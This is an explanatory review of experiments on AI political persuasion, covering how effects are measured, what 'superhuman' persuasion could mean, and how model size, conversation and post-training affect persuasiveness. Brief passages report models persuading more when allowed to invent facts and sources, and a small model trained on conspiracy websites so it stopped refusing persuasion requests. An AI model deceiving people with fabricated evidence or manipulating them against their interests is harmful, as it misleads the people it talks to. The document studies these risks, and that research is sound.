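# Model Size, Diminishing Returns and the Prospect of Superhuman Persuasion

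## How is persuasion measured, and what would count as superhuman?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, want or do. Most research on it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from very large collections of text and can argue for almost any position within seconds. Campaigns, charities, advertisers and fraudsters all depend on persuasion, and good human persuaders are scarce. A program that argued as well as a good canvasser could hold millions of conversations at once.

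In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave each reader one fixed text of about 200 words. They found that the largest models of the day wrote only slightly more persuasive texts than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Yet Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems now change opinions more than champion debaters and professional canvassers do in live text conversation. To tell whether these findings conflict, we need to know what the researchers measured and what "better than human" means.

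### A persuasion experiment, step by step

Researchers recruit thousands of people, usually online and for a small payment, and ask them to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each person to a treatment or control group. The treatment group reads a persuasive message or chats for several minutes with a language model instructed to persuade them. The control group does neither. Everyone then rates their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the treatment group's average final rating minus the control group's, in percentage points (pp).

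Suppose a treatment group and a control group, each of 1,000 people, rate the statement "The city should charge drivers to enter the centre", and both average 45. After the conversations, the treatment group averages 56 and the control group 47. The persuasive effect is 56 − 47 = 9 pp. Subtracting the control group's average removes the two-point rise that occurred without any attempt to persuade, perhaps because the first question set people thinking. Random assignment makes this comparison fair. If people had chosen whether to talk to the chatbot, one group might have had more curious and undecided people.

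The 9 pp average could mean that everyone moved by nine points, or that one person in ten moved by ninety and the rest did not move.

Some experiments skip the first rating. In the single-message experiment, 25,982 US adults gave their opinion once, either after reading a message or without reading any. Random assignment makes that comparison valid, and a first rating would add precision. Suppose individual ratings in the invented case have a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error of the difference is 30 × √(2/1000), or about 1.3 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 6.4 to 11.6 pp. If first and second ratings correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the first one reduces the unexplained standard deviation to 18 points and narrows the interval to between 7.4 and 10.6 pp. That is still too wide to tell a 9 pp persuader from a 10 pp one. Researchers would need roughly 5,000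 people for each persuader to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference. Gaps between language models are often about this size, which is why the experiments have grown so large. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, used 76,977 participants.

Several design choices, including what the control group does, change what the final number means. In the contest with expert humans, the control group chatted with ChatGPT about a neutral, non-political subject, so the comparison excludes any effect a friendly chat alone has on people's ratings.

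The measured effect also depends on the scale. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) asked for agreement on a five-point scale, then counted any support as yes and indifference or opposition as no. An effect on that measure is a change in the share of supporters, not in the average rating. Someone who moves from 48 to 53 on a 0 to 100 scale contributes only five points to a change in the average rating, but counts as a new supporter on a yes/no measure. In a hypothetical study, the same conversations might raise the average rating by 9 points and the share of supporters by 15. Both figures could be reported as "percentage points", but they should not be compared.

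Most published effects are measured minutes after exposure, but they can shrink over time. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot's effect fell from 0.36 to 0.21 points on a five-point scale when people were asked again five weeks later.

A cheaper method asks people how persuasive they find a text instead of measuring whether their opinions change. For OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the safety report on one of the company's models, raters scored human and AI arguments from 1 to 5. Chen, Kalla and colleagues object that perceived persuasiveness rarely correlates with actual persuasiveness. This is a serious objection, because a reader can admire an argument without changing their mind. Such ratings, whether high or low, are therefore weak evidence of whether a text changes minds.

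### Political advertising as a yardstick

Whether 9 pp is a lot depends on what ordinary persuasion achieves. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential campaign in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. Each week some participants watched campaign advertisements and others watched one for car insurance. On average an advertisement moved the candidate's favourability by 0.05 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or a little over 1 pp on a 0 to 100 scale. The effect on voting intention was 0.7 pp, too small to distinguish from zero. A later list of corrections, *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)*, leaves both averages unchanged. It also gives the largest effect in any single week as 0.43 points, nearly nine times the average. The advertisements'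 effects differed no more than expected by chance, so a researcher who had run only that week's experiment could have reported an unusually persuasive advertisement when the large effect was probably due to chance.

Results from real votes are similar. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomized where a set of advertisements ran and found only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote.

A chatbot's 9 pp is many times these figures for advertising, but the choice of topic may explain some of the gap. Most people have firm views of presidential candidates by the time they vote, while many have hardly thought about the policy questions used in AI experiments. Chen, Kalla and Le made a fairer comparison by testing a real advocacy video of 30 to 60 seconds and four chatbots on the same question, whether illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. On the yes/no measure,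 the video raised support by 13.5 pp and the chatbots by an average of 20.3 pp, about one and a half times as much. The chatbots also had much longer to persuade people, with a typical conversation lasting seven turns and including about 600 words from the chatbot.

### What "larger" means for a language model

One of the two measures of model size used in studies is the number of parameters, the values inside a model that training adjusts. The open models in the single-message experiment ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The companies behind the two commercial models, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude-3-Opus, had not published their sizes, so the researchers assumed 300 billion for each.

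The other measure is pre-training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to teach a model to predict the next fragment of text, or token, over trillions of tokens. For the open models in the *levers* study, this comes to six operations per parameter per token. The two measures can rank models differently. Llama3-8B has 8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5-14B has 14 billion, but Llama3-8B took more than twice the computation because its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for Qwen1.5-14B.

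Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining, such as training it on sample dialogues so that it follows instructions and stays on topic. Companies keep their methods largely secret, so comparing two commercial models mixes the effect of size with the effect of post-training. In the single-message experiment, the researchers avoided this problem for the 22 open models by post-training all of them on the same 10,000 examples.

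### Four claims about limits

Discussions of AI persuasion often run together four claims about limits. They are about different things, and each can be true without the others.

Diminishing returns to model size mean that each further gain in persuasive effect takes a bigger increase in size than the last. Suppose that every tenfold increase in parameters adds 2 pp. Starting from 1 billion parameters, the first 2 pp takes 9 billion more, and the next 2 pp takes another 90 billion. Further gains eventually require impractically large models, but they never stop. A curve of the form *effect = a + b × log(size)* has no maximum, whereas an S-shaped logistic curve levels off at a maximum. Over the range of sizes tested so far, the two can look much alike. Hackenburg and colleagues fitted both kinds to their single-message results, and a curve with a maximum fitted best, though not by a wide margin.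 When they wrote that model scaling might soon reach "an effective ceiling", they meant that further growth in size would add very little.

Any limit on how persuasive a single message can be would come from the format. Two hundred words hold only a few arguments, and the writer has to guess the reader's objections, so even a perfect writer might not exceed some fixed effect. That limit would not apply to a persuader who can hear objections and answer them.

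An audience limit would be a limit on how far people can be persuaded by anyone, human or machine, in any format. *Risks from AI persuasion* offers an evolutionary argument for something like it: we should not expect people to change their actions in important ways after short encounters with parties they have no reason to trust. This is plausible, but the essay adds that friends and partners probably have far more influence, and that AI systems could have a great deal if people spend a lot of time with them. The limit, if there is one, may therefore depend on time and trust. It may also be far above what persuaders achieve today, in which case we could not use it to predict how much more persuasive the next, larger model would be.

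Limited reach means that few people hear the message. Chen, Kalla and colleagues use an old distinction from political science between receiving a message and accepting it. Experiments measure acceptance, because participants have agreed in advance to pay attention. If a chatbot moves the people it talks to by 9 pp, but only 2 voters in 100 ever talk to it, average opinion in the electorate moves by 0.18 pp. As Tadepalli (2026) writes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, "AIs can out-debate you, but they ...". Even a persuader with unlimited skill can have limited reach, and a mediocre one inside an app with a billion users could still shift a great many opinions.

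### Bars for "superhuman"

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He added that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes", and Lee (2023) reported the forecast as a warning in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*. Altman's post did not define superhuman persuasion, and at least four very different definitions are possible.

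The lowest bar is the average person. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which set danger levels for the company's own models, rated persuasion comparable to a conversation with "a typical randomly-assigned individual" as only "Medium", the second of four levels. The rationale was that even middling persuasion becomes a concern when it costs almost nothing to produce.

The next comparison is with professionals, where the task matters as much as the people. Canvassers talk to people on doorsteps and debaters speak before judges, so a contest in typed chat takes both out of the medium they know best. Winning it would not show that an AI is more persuasive than they are in speech.

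A stricter standard requires AI to outperform the best individuals. Morris and colleagues proposed a general scale of AI ability, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces. The scale has steps at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a system counts as superhuman only if it outperforms every human. Because beating the average debater would not meet this standard, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with each human persuader separately as well as with each group. OpenAI's system card for o1 uses a looser test, which defines "clear superhuman performance" as above the 95th percentile. That percentile is the chance that raters score a random AI argument above a random human one from an internet debate forum. The test compares individual arguments, so a model could pass without being more persuasive than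 the best human writers.

The highest standard is the ability to persuade almost anyone of almost anything. OpenAI's 2023 framework came close to this with its "Critical" level, which described a model that could get nearly anybody to act on a belief contrary to their own interest as "a superhuman persuasive threat". The company removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. An average shift in ratings measures something different, because a persuader could beat every living human by 5 pp and still leave most people's minds, and nearly all of their actions, unchanged.

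Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, uses four similar tiers: the median human, the median professional at their own job, the peak human, and "genuinely superhuman persuasion", which means being meaningfully better than the peak human in several important respects. Linch's examples of peak humans are Henry Kissinger and Zhou Enlai at diplomacy and Bill Clinton at in-person political talk. Linch defines persuasion broadly, including deception, building relationships, capturing attention and reshaping what people want as well as argument. On that definition, Linch places current systems somewhere between the median human and the median professional, well below what the laboratory contests alone would suggest.

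Whether Altman's forecast has come true therefore depends on what counts as superhuman. In typed conversations about policy, AI has been more persuasive than the best individuals researchers have managed to recruit. None of the experiments comes close to testing whether a model could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest, and it is hard to see how an ethical experiment could.

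## Do larger models write more persuasive messages?

Larger models write more persuasive messages, but the gain from each extra parameter shrinks quickly as models grow. The main evidence is the single-message experiment that Hackenburg and colleagues ran in April and May 2024 with 24 models, ranging from one with 70 million parameters to the best commercial systems at the time.

### How the experiment worked

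The researchers chose ten positions on US policy, such as abolishing the electoral college, requiring people to work to receive Medicaid, and privatizing more of veterans' healthcare. Earlier work had shown that opinion on these positions could change, and average opinion among both Democrats and Republicans was moderate, which left room for it to shift. Each model wrote three messages for each position, 720 in all. One prompt asked for an argument of around 200 words that would persuade someone to agree. None of the prompts gave the model advice on technique or information about the reader.

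The 22 open models came from five families. A family is a set of models that one developer releases in several sizes, usually with a similar design and much the same training text, so comparing models within a family comes close to isolating the effect of size. For a human comparison, the team used ten messages written by researchers, one per position. Tappin and others had found these messages persuasive in an earlier experiment, though professional speechwriters might have written better ones.

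Three-quarters of the 25,982 participants read an AI message, 5% read a human one and 20% read nothing. Everyone then answered four questions about the position, each on a 0 to 100 scale. The researchers divided the AI readers equally among four size bands. The lowest band had 14 models and the top two had only two each, so roughly 2,400 people read messages by Claude-3-Opus but about 350 read messages by each small model. The experiment therefore measures the trend across sizes much better than the persuasiveness of any single small model.

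### What a tenfold increase adds

A message by a model of average size, which the paper gives as 37.9 billion parameters, moved opinion by 5.77 pp. The effect rose by 1.26 pp for every one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the parameter count. For any two models, the fitted relation is:

*difference in effect = 1.26 × ln(larger size ÷ smaller size)*

Doubling a model's size adds about 0.9 pp (ln 2 ≈ 0.69), and a tenfold increase adds about 2.9 pp (ln 10 ≈ 2.30). The 95% confidence interval for the coefficient runs from 0.65 to 1.87, which puts the gain from a tenfold increase between 1.5 and 4.3 pp.

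The relation held when the researchers compared only models within the same family, and when they dropped the smallest model, Pythia-70M, whose messages readers often recognised as machine-written. It also held when they assumed that the two commercial models had a trillion parameters or more instead of 300 billion.

Whether 2.9 pp is small is a matter of judgement. It is half the average effect of a message, yet Hackenburg and colleagues describe the best commercial models as "barely more persuasive" than models a tenth of their size. They base this partly on direct comparisons, in which neither Claude-3-Opus nor GPT-4-Turbo was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. But only about 350 people read messages by that model. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, a comparison of this size would miss a true difference of 3 pp more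 often than not. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models are equally persuasive. The fitted line also predicts a gap of 4.7 pp between models with 7 billion and 300 billion parameters.

Model size also matters less than chance differences between messages. The effects of individual messages varied with a standard deviation of 3.42 pp, even after accounting for the issue, the model and its size. If those effects follow a bell curve, the best of three messages will on average beat a typical one by 0.85 standard deviations, or 2.9 pp. A campaign that asked one model for three drafts and used the best would gain about as much as it would by switching to a model ten times larger, but it would have to identify the best draft, probably by testing them on people.

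None of the 24 models wrote messages that were significantly more persuasive than the human-written ones, and several models with 7 to 13 billion parameters wrote messages that were about as persuasive. A model also did not need expensive post-training to reach this level. In a pilot with 2,325 people, the team post-trained Meta's Llama-2-7B on 10,000 examples from a public dataset and found no significant difference in persuasiveness between its messages and those of Meta's own post-trained version. The pilot was too small to rule out a modest difference, but it suggests that anyone able to run a small open model can produce political messages of roughly human quality.

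### Coherence and staying on topic

To find out why larger models did better, Hackenburg and colleagues measured each message's length, readability, variety of vocabulary, and share of moral and emotional words. None of these significantly predicted persuasive effect. Length was unlikely to, because every prompt asked for about 200 words.

Task completion did predict how persuasive a model's messages were. The researchers scored each message out of 3, with one point each for being legible, addressing the assigned issue and arguing for the assigned side. Two of them scored 200 messages by hand and agreed on 96.8% of the judgements. GPT-4, which agreed with the human scores 96% of the time, then scored the whole set. Models averaging 2 or less did not persuade at all, and persuasive effect rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Larger models scored higher, and once the researchers adjusted for the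 score, the link between size and persuasive effect shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant.

In a hypothetical example, a small model and a large model each write ten messages. Eight of the small model's messages are sound and move readers by 8 pp each, but the other two are off topic and move nobody, so its average is 6.4 pp. All ten of the large model's messages are sound and also move readers by 8 pp each. The large model's average is 1.6 pp higher although its arguments are no better, and excluding the small model's two failures would close the gap.

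If task completion explains the whole effect of size, larger models would be little more persuasive, because Claude-3-Opus and GPT-4-Turbo already scored 3 out of 3 on it. But the score was designed to detect failure. A dull but competent paragraph gets the same three points as a brilliant one, so a full score doesn't show whether better arguments are still possible. The statistical adjustment also has a weakness, which Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge. They did not assign task completion at random, and models that write coherently probably differ from incoherent ones in other ways, such as how much they know about Medicaid. Adjusting for coherence would then attribute part of the effect of knowledge to coherence.

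### Is there a ceiling?

The logarithmic relation does not imply a ceiling on persuasiveness. On that curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be 2.9 percentage points more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion would be 5.8 percentage points more persuasive. The idea of a ceiling comes from two further analyses, the task-completion analysis and a comparison of different curves. The researchers preregistered neither, meaning they had not publicly committed to these analyses before seeing the data. The results may still be right, but researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the data are more likely to find a pattern that arose by chance.

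Only the published version compares curves. The best fit is a log-logistic curve, which levels off. Extended beyond the data, it predicts that a 3-trillion-parameter model would have an advantage of less than 1 percentage point over a 300-billion-parameter model, and a 30-trillion-parameter model an advantage of 1.25 points. A power-law curve, which keeps rising, predicts an advantage of as much as 5 points. The researchers note that the difference between 1 and 5 points could matter a great deal in an election.

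The evidence for the log-logistic curve, which levels off, over the logarithmic one is mixed. The AIC and BIC are scores that reward a close fit and penalise complexity, and lower is better. The log-logistic curve's AIC is 9.4 lower, a substantial difference by the usual rules of thumb. Its BIC, which penalises complexity more heavily, is only 1.5 lower, a very small difference. The researchers also fitted each curve to all the models but one and predicted the one left out. The average error was 1.40 for the log-logistic curve and 1.47 for the logarithmic one. When they tested the original logarithmic line for a bend by adding squared and cubed terms, they found no evidence of one.

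The two methods may disagree because they weight the models differently. The curve comparison used individual participants' answers, and half of the people who read AI messages read one by one of the four largest models. The apparent levelling off therefore depends heavily on two open models of about 70 billion parameters and two commercial models. The commercial models' developers post-trained them by undisclosed methods. If that made their messages a little less persuasive, the curve would seem to flatten at the top even if size still helped. Hackenburg and colleagues think this unlikely, because both models wrote every message they were asked for and because training a model to persuade badly would probably harm its writing in general. The first reason rules out refusals, but a model with a mild tendency towards balanced, cautious prose could also have written every message.

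The guessed sizes are less of a problem. If Claude-3-Opus and GPT-4-Turbo have more than 300 billion parameters, their results took an even bigger increase in size, and returns diminish faster than the fitted line implies. Unconfirmed reports put the commercial models at around 1.7 trillion. When the researchers assumed that figure, the curves that level off fit better than the others by a wider margin, 15 to 25 points on the AIC. The fitted line would overstate how fast returns diminish only if the true sizes were well below 300 billion.

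Differences between issues matter more for anyone who wants to use the result. The gain from size varied across the ten issues with a standard deviation of 0.87 around the average of 1.26. A tenfold increase in size adds 0.9 pp on an issue one standard deviation below the average and 4.9 pp on an issue one standard deviation above it. In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, the preprint of the same study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) report that messages against affirmative action moved people little, and larger models did not do much better. Messages for privatizing veterans' healthcare moved people far more, and size helped more. The preprint gives two possible explanations. Size may really help more on some issues, or it may multiply whatever effect a message has, so that a doubling adds 1 pp where messages are powerful and 0.5 pp where they are weak. Ten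 issues are too few to tell which explanation is right. The estimated correlation between an issue's average effect and its gain from size was 0.35, with an interval from −0.43 to 0.86.

Hackenburg and colleagues also say it is plausible that larger models have persuasive abilities that did not show in messages this short. They put the ceiling for their setting at about 12 percentage points, roughly twice the average effect, and add that models trained specifically to persuade might exceed it.

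Hackenburg and colleagues worded their claims more cautiously in the published paper than in the preprint. They replaced "log scaling law" in the title with "diminishing returns", a fair change given that another curve had fitted better. In the preprint, task completion "appears to account for" the advantage of larger models, while in the published abstract it is a "potential mediator". They also changed "will" to "may" in the prediction that further scaling "will not much increase" persuasiveness, and the "imminent ceiling" became an effective ceiling that "we may soon reach". The main estimates of 5.77 and 1.26 did not change. The published paper makes a stronger case for a ceiling in one way, because it includes evidence, absent from the preprint, that the curve itself levels off. Bocconi University, where one of the team works, still announced the result as a sign that "we may be hitting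 the ceiling" for single messages, although the data support diminishing returns much better than a ceiling.

### Anthropic's newer generations

In April 2024 Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, by Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues. Its results look more like steady progress. The company tested five of its Claude models, some of them small, cheap "compact" models and the others larger "frontier" ones. In both classes, each new generation was more persuasive than the one before. Claude 3 Opus was the most persuasive model. Human-written arguments scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

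The study used 28 topics on which few people have settled views, such as the regulation of emotional AI companions and ethical rules for space exploration, with one claim for and one against each. Models and people wrote arguments of about 250 words. The human writers had no particular training in persuasion, but the best could earn a bonus. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument and rated the claim again. The study had 3,832 participants, and three people judged each argument.

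Anthropic had no control group that rated the same claims twice without reading an argument. Instead, some participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and hardly changed their answers. This is a weak check, because people who would never shift on such facts might easily shift by a point on space ethics just from being asked twice. The absolute size of the effects is therefore uncertain, but the ranking of the models is more reliable, since any such drift would have affected all their scores alike.

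Anthropic describes the pattern as a scaling trend, in which models become more persuasive "as models get larger and more capable". But the company had not published the sizes of these models, and successive generations also differ in their training text and post-training. Size may explain some of the improvement from Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus, but the study cannot show how much. Its findings therefore do not contradict those of Hackenburg and colleagues, who varied size while holding post-training constant for the open models. Both could be right if developers keep finding ways to make models write better at any given size. The topics may also have made differences between writers easier to detect, because readers' views can shift more on unfamiliar questions.

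Anthropic also compared four prompts for each topic. Asking for logical reasoning worked better than asking for rhetoric and emotional appeal, and the most persuasive prompt allowed the model to invent facts and sources. Each model's score is an average over all four prompts, so it partly reflects how persuasive the model was when it could make up evidence.

### Messages by the models of 2025 and 2026

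Much less is known about newer models. Chen and colleagues point out that the 24-model experiment included no model more advanced than Claude-3-Opus and GPT-4-Turbo. They tested later models themselves, but in conversations rather than with single messages. Hackenburg and colleagues measured 200-word messages by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 in their *levers* study, as a comparison for dialogue. In October 2026 Linch wrote that humanity understands AI's persuasive abilities substantially worse than AI's abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity.

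OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* (2025) comes closest to a comparison across later models. OpenAI repeated its comparison with human arguments from an internet forum, and arguments by GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini all had an 80 to 90% chance of scoring above a randomly chosen human one. OpenAI also showed people pairs of short political messages and asked which was more persuasive. Messages by o1 beat those by GPT-4o 53.3% of the time, where 50% would be a tie, and GPT-4o beat the newer o3-mini. OpenAI had built o1 and o3-mini to reason at length before answering, which seems to have done little to make short political messages more persuasive. Like all such ratings, these are weak evidence of whether messages change minds, and OpenAI did not disclose the models' sizes. Still, the results don't suggest that single messages were quickly becoming more persuasive.

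*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* is sometimes useful for such questions because it pools earlier experiments.

The 2025 meta-analysis found no significant difference in persuasiveness between GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 models. But it included only five, four and three studies of them, respectively, far too few to detect a difference of the size discussed here.

Newer models may now be more persuasive than human writers in at least one kind of message. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared charity appeals by GPT-4.5 with appeals by people. Participants read and rated six posts in the style of social media, and could give part of a ten-cent bonus to each charity. In one experiment the human writers had an academic background in behavioural science, and in the other they were members of the public whom the researchers paid to raise as much as possible.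 The model's appeals outperformed the human ones in both experiments. None of the 24 models of 2024 outperformed human political messages, but the task, the writers and the measure were all different, so we cannot tell how much of the change comes from the newer model. We also cannot isolate the effect of size, because the study tested only one model.

Further training can also make a small model more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on conspiracy websites, which stopped it from refusing requests to persuade. They then trained it on the arguments Anthropic released with its 2024 study. In an experiment with 835 people, texts by the model with this extra training changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than texts by the conspiracy-trained version.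 Texts by GPT-4, by all accounts a far larger model, did no better than a neutral text.

That last result is surprising given the 2024 experiment, in which GPT-4-Turbo wrote some of the most persuasive messages. With about 170 people in each group, Dalmiere and colleagues could easily have missed an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation. The gain from training is also relative to a model that had already been trained on text from conspiracy websites. That model may have been an unusually poor persuader, so an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model might have gained less.

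## Does size matter more once the model can hold a conversation?

Larger models are also more persuasive in conversation, but there is no clear sign that size matters more than it does in single messages. Better post-training and a different prompt can each add as much persuasiveness as a tenfold increase in size. Most of the evidence comes from the *levers* study by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025.

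### The design of the *levers* study

The team ran three experiments with British adults between December 2024 and May 2025. In total, 42,357 people took part, some of them more than once, so the published count is 76,977 participants. Each person answered three questions about a political issue on a 0 to 100 scale and explained their view in writing. They then chatted with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them to take a particular side, or to hold that view more strongly if they already agreed. They had to stay for two turns and could continue for up to ten. They earned nothing extra by staying, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards they answered the three questions again. Most people in the control group chatted with a model about something neutral, such as cats or e-books.

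The first experiment compared 13 models on ten issues, such as whether Britain should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. A second round of conversations, all with GPT-4o, covered 697 further issues. The other two experiments used the same 697 issues to test ways of making particular models more persuasive. The researchers also randomized which prompt the model got and whether it received information about the person, so they could estimate the effect of each change while averaging over the others.

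### Conversation against a single message

Some participants read a message of about 200 words instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's messages moved opinion by 6.1 pp, and its conversations moved it by 2.9 pp more. GPT-4.5's messages moved opinion by 6.9 pp, and its conversations moved it by 3.6 pp more. Hackenburg and colleagues report these extra gains as 41% and 52%. The second figure is 3.6 divided by 6.9, but 2.9 divided by 6.1 is about 48%, so 41% looks slightly too low.

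The conversations differed from the single messages in more than the back-and-forth. A person can read 200 words in about a minute, while a nine-minute conversation leaves time for many more arguments, and some of the gain may come from that extra material. Models in conversation were also prompted to follow one of eight persuasion strategies, while models writing single messages were given none. This probably mattered little, because on average the eight strategies did about 0.3 pp better than a plain instruction to persuade in the first experiment and slightly worse in the third.

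The advantage of conversation may not last. A month after the first experiment, the team asked people for their opinions again. Among those who replied, the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o had fallen from 8.8 to 3.2 pp, and the effect of a message from 6.1 to 3.0 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues emphasise that 36 to 42% of the conversations' effect survived, but about half of the message's effect did. On these figures, a campaign that cared about opinion a month later would have gained almost nothing by holding conversations instead of sending messages. However, few people had read messages, so conversation could still have an advantage of up to 2 pp.

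### An experiment that found no gain from conversation

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found little benefit from interaction even in the short term. They ran two experiments in May 2024 with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on teachers who bring their political views into the classroom. In both, GPT-4 argued against the person's starting opinion. The researchers meant to choose a side at random for people who began neutral, but a programming error in the immigration experiment gave all of these people arguments for more immigration.

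Some participants read a generic message and others read one tailored to their background. A third group had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 argued its case. A fourth had a six-turn "motivational interview", in which GPT-4 asked questions to help people persuade themselves of the new position and had instructions not to introduce new arguments. Most of these treatments moved opinion by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. The conversation in which GPT-4 argued was about as persuasive as the generic message. The motivational interview was often the least persuasive, and on immigration it had no reliable effect.

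Sample size may explain part of the conflict with the *levers* study. Each of Argyle's groups had only about 310 people, enough to detect differences of roughly 1.5 pp or more. If conversation makes any message 50% more persuasive, it would add 1.5 pp to a message that moves people by 3 pp, and the experiments could easily have missed that. They would probably have detected the 3 pp gain found in the *levers* study. Even if a real gain was hard to detect, the estimates should have generally favoured conversation, and they did not.

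The differences in design probably matter more. Argyle and colleagues wanted to know whether engaging with an argument makes it more convincing, so they tried to keep the arguments similar across groups. One-sentence summaries of GPT-4's arguments overlapped heavily between the messages and the conversations. The conversations in this study also took a few minutes at most, compared with nine in the *levers* study, where the models could add any amount of new material. If conversation works mainly by giving the persuader room for more facts, both results could be right. Tailoring is an unlikely explanation, because GPT-4 had information about the person's background in both kinds of conversation but not when it wrote the generic message. Any benefit from that information would have favoured conversation.

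The people and topics differed too. Participants in Argyle's experiments, none of whom initially agreed with the chatbot, moved by a few points, while people in the *levers* study who initially disagreed moved by an average of 15.2 pp. Many Americans have firm opinions on Argyle's topics, immigration and politics in schools, and conversation may add less where almost no method of persuasion works well.

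### What ten times the computation adds

Hackenburg and colleagues measured a model's size by the computation used to pre-train it. Across 17 models without special training in persuasion, each tenfold increase in computation added 1.59 percentage points to the persuasive effect of a conversation (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13).

That figure mixes commercial models with ten open models that the team post-trained on the same 100,000 examples of ordinary dialogue. Among the ten open models, where post-training cannot explain the differences, a tenfold increase added 1.83 pp (1.42 to 2.25). The smallest, Qwen1.5-0.5B (half a billion parameters), moved opinion by 1.2 pp, and the largest, Llama3-405B (405 billion), moved it by 8.7 pp.

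The gains were larger at the bottom of this range. For each tenfold increase in computation, the effect rose by about 3 pp between Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-7B, and by about 1.4 pp between Qwen1.5-7B and Llama3-405B. A curve predicted the open models somewhat better than a straight line, but by less than two standard errors, so the researchers kept the line. Even the straight line implies diminishing returns, as the logarithmic curve for single messages did, because it rises by the same amount for each tenfold increase in computation.

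Among the models that had been post-trained by their developers, the slope was 0.32 pp, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. That interval only just includes the slope found in the open models, so the result does not show that size has stopped mattering. There were few models to compare, and the figures for the computation used to train the commercial ones are outside estimates. For GPT-4o, the paper uses one estimate in its main analysis and lists another, four times as high, in its supplement.

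Size was a poor guide to which commercial model would persuade best. The paper estimates that Grok-3 took about 12 times as much computation as GPT-4o, which on the overall slope should have made it 1.7 percentage points more persuasive. But the March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok-3 by 9.1.

### Why the two slopes are hard to compare

A tenfold increase in parameters added about 2.9 pp in the single-message experiment, while a tenfold increase in computation added 1.83 pp in conversation. The difference doesn't establish that size matters less in conversation, because computation depends on how much text the developer used as well as on the number of parameters.

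Suppose a developer builds a model with ten times the parameters and trains it on the same text. Computation grows tenfold, and the expected gain in conversation is 1.83 pp, less than the gain in single messages. If the developer also uses ten times as much text, computation grows a hundredfold and the expected gain in conversation rises to 3.66 pp, which exceeds the single-message gain. The gains would be equal if training text grew a little less than fourfold for every tenfold increase in parameters.

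We can work this out for the open models in the *levers* study. Qwen1.5-72B has 144 times the parameters of Qwen1.5-0.5B but was trained on only 1.25 times as much text. Meta trained its 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter Llama models on the same amount of text. Within either family, a tenfold increase in parameters therefore corresponds to a gain of 1.8 to 1.9 pp. The largest Llama model was trained on about six times as much text as the smallest Qwen model, and the gain between those two is 2.3 pp per tenfold increase in parameters. All these values fall inside the single-message interval of 1.5 to 4.3 pp.

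The two experiments also took place in different countries, with different issues and mostly different models, so small differences between their slopes mean little. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that size could bring greater returns in conversation than in single messages. A proper test would have the same range of models write messages and hold conversations about the same issues. Only GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 did both in the *levers* study. Conversation added 2.9 pp for GPT-4o and 3.6 pp for the larger GPT-4.5, a difference well within the margin of error.

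### Post-training

Several other changes added as much as a tenfold increase in computation, or more. The *levers* study gives these estimates:

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computation, same post-training | 1.8 pp |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 pp |
| Reward model selects replies, open models | 2.3 pp |
| Reward model selects replies, commercial models | 0.6 pp |
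| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, open models | 0.3 pp, not significant |
| Prompt for facts and evidence instead of a plain instruction | 2.3 pp |
| Information about the person | 0.4 pp |

The difference between the two versions of GPT-4o is the most striking, because Hackenburg and colleagues believe that the versions are the same size and differ only in post-training. The difference is 3.5 pp, or 3.15 pp without the conversations in which a reward model selected the replies. They predict that a model with 100 times the computation of today's largest would gain about as much, 3.2 pp. OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed between the versions, so attributing the difference to post-training is an inference.

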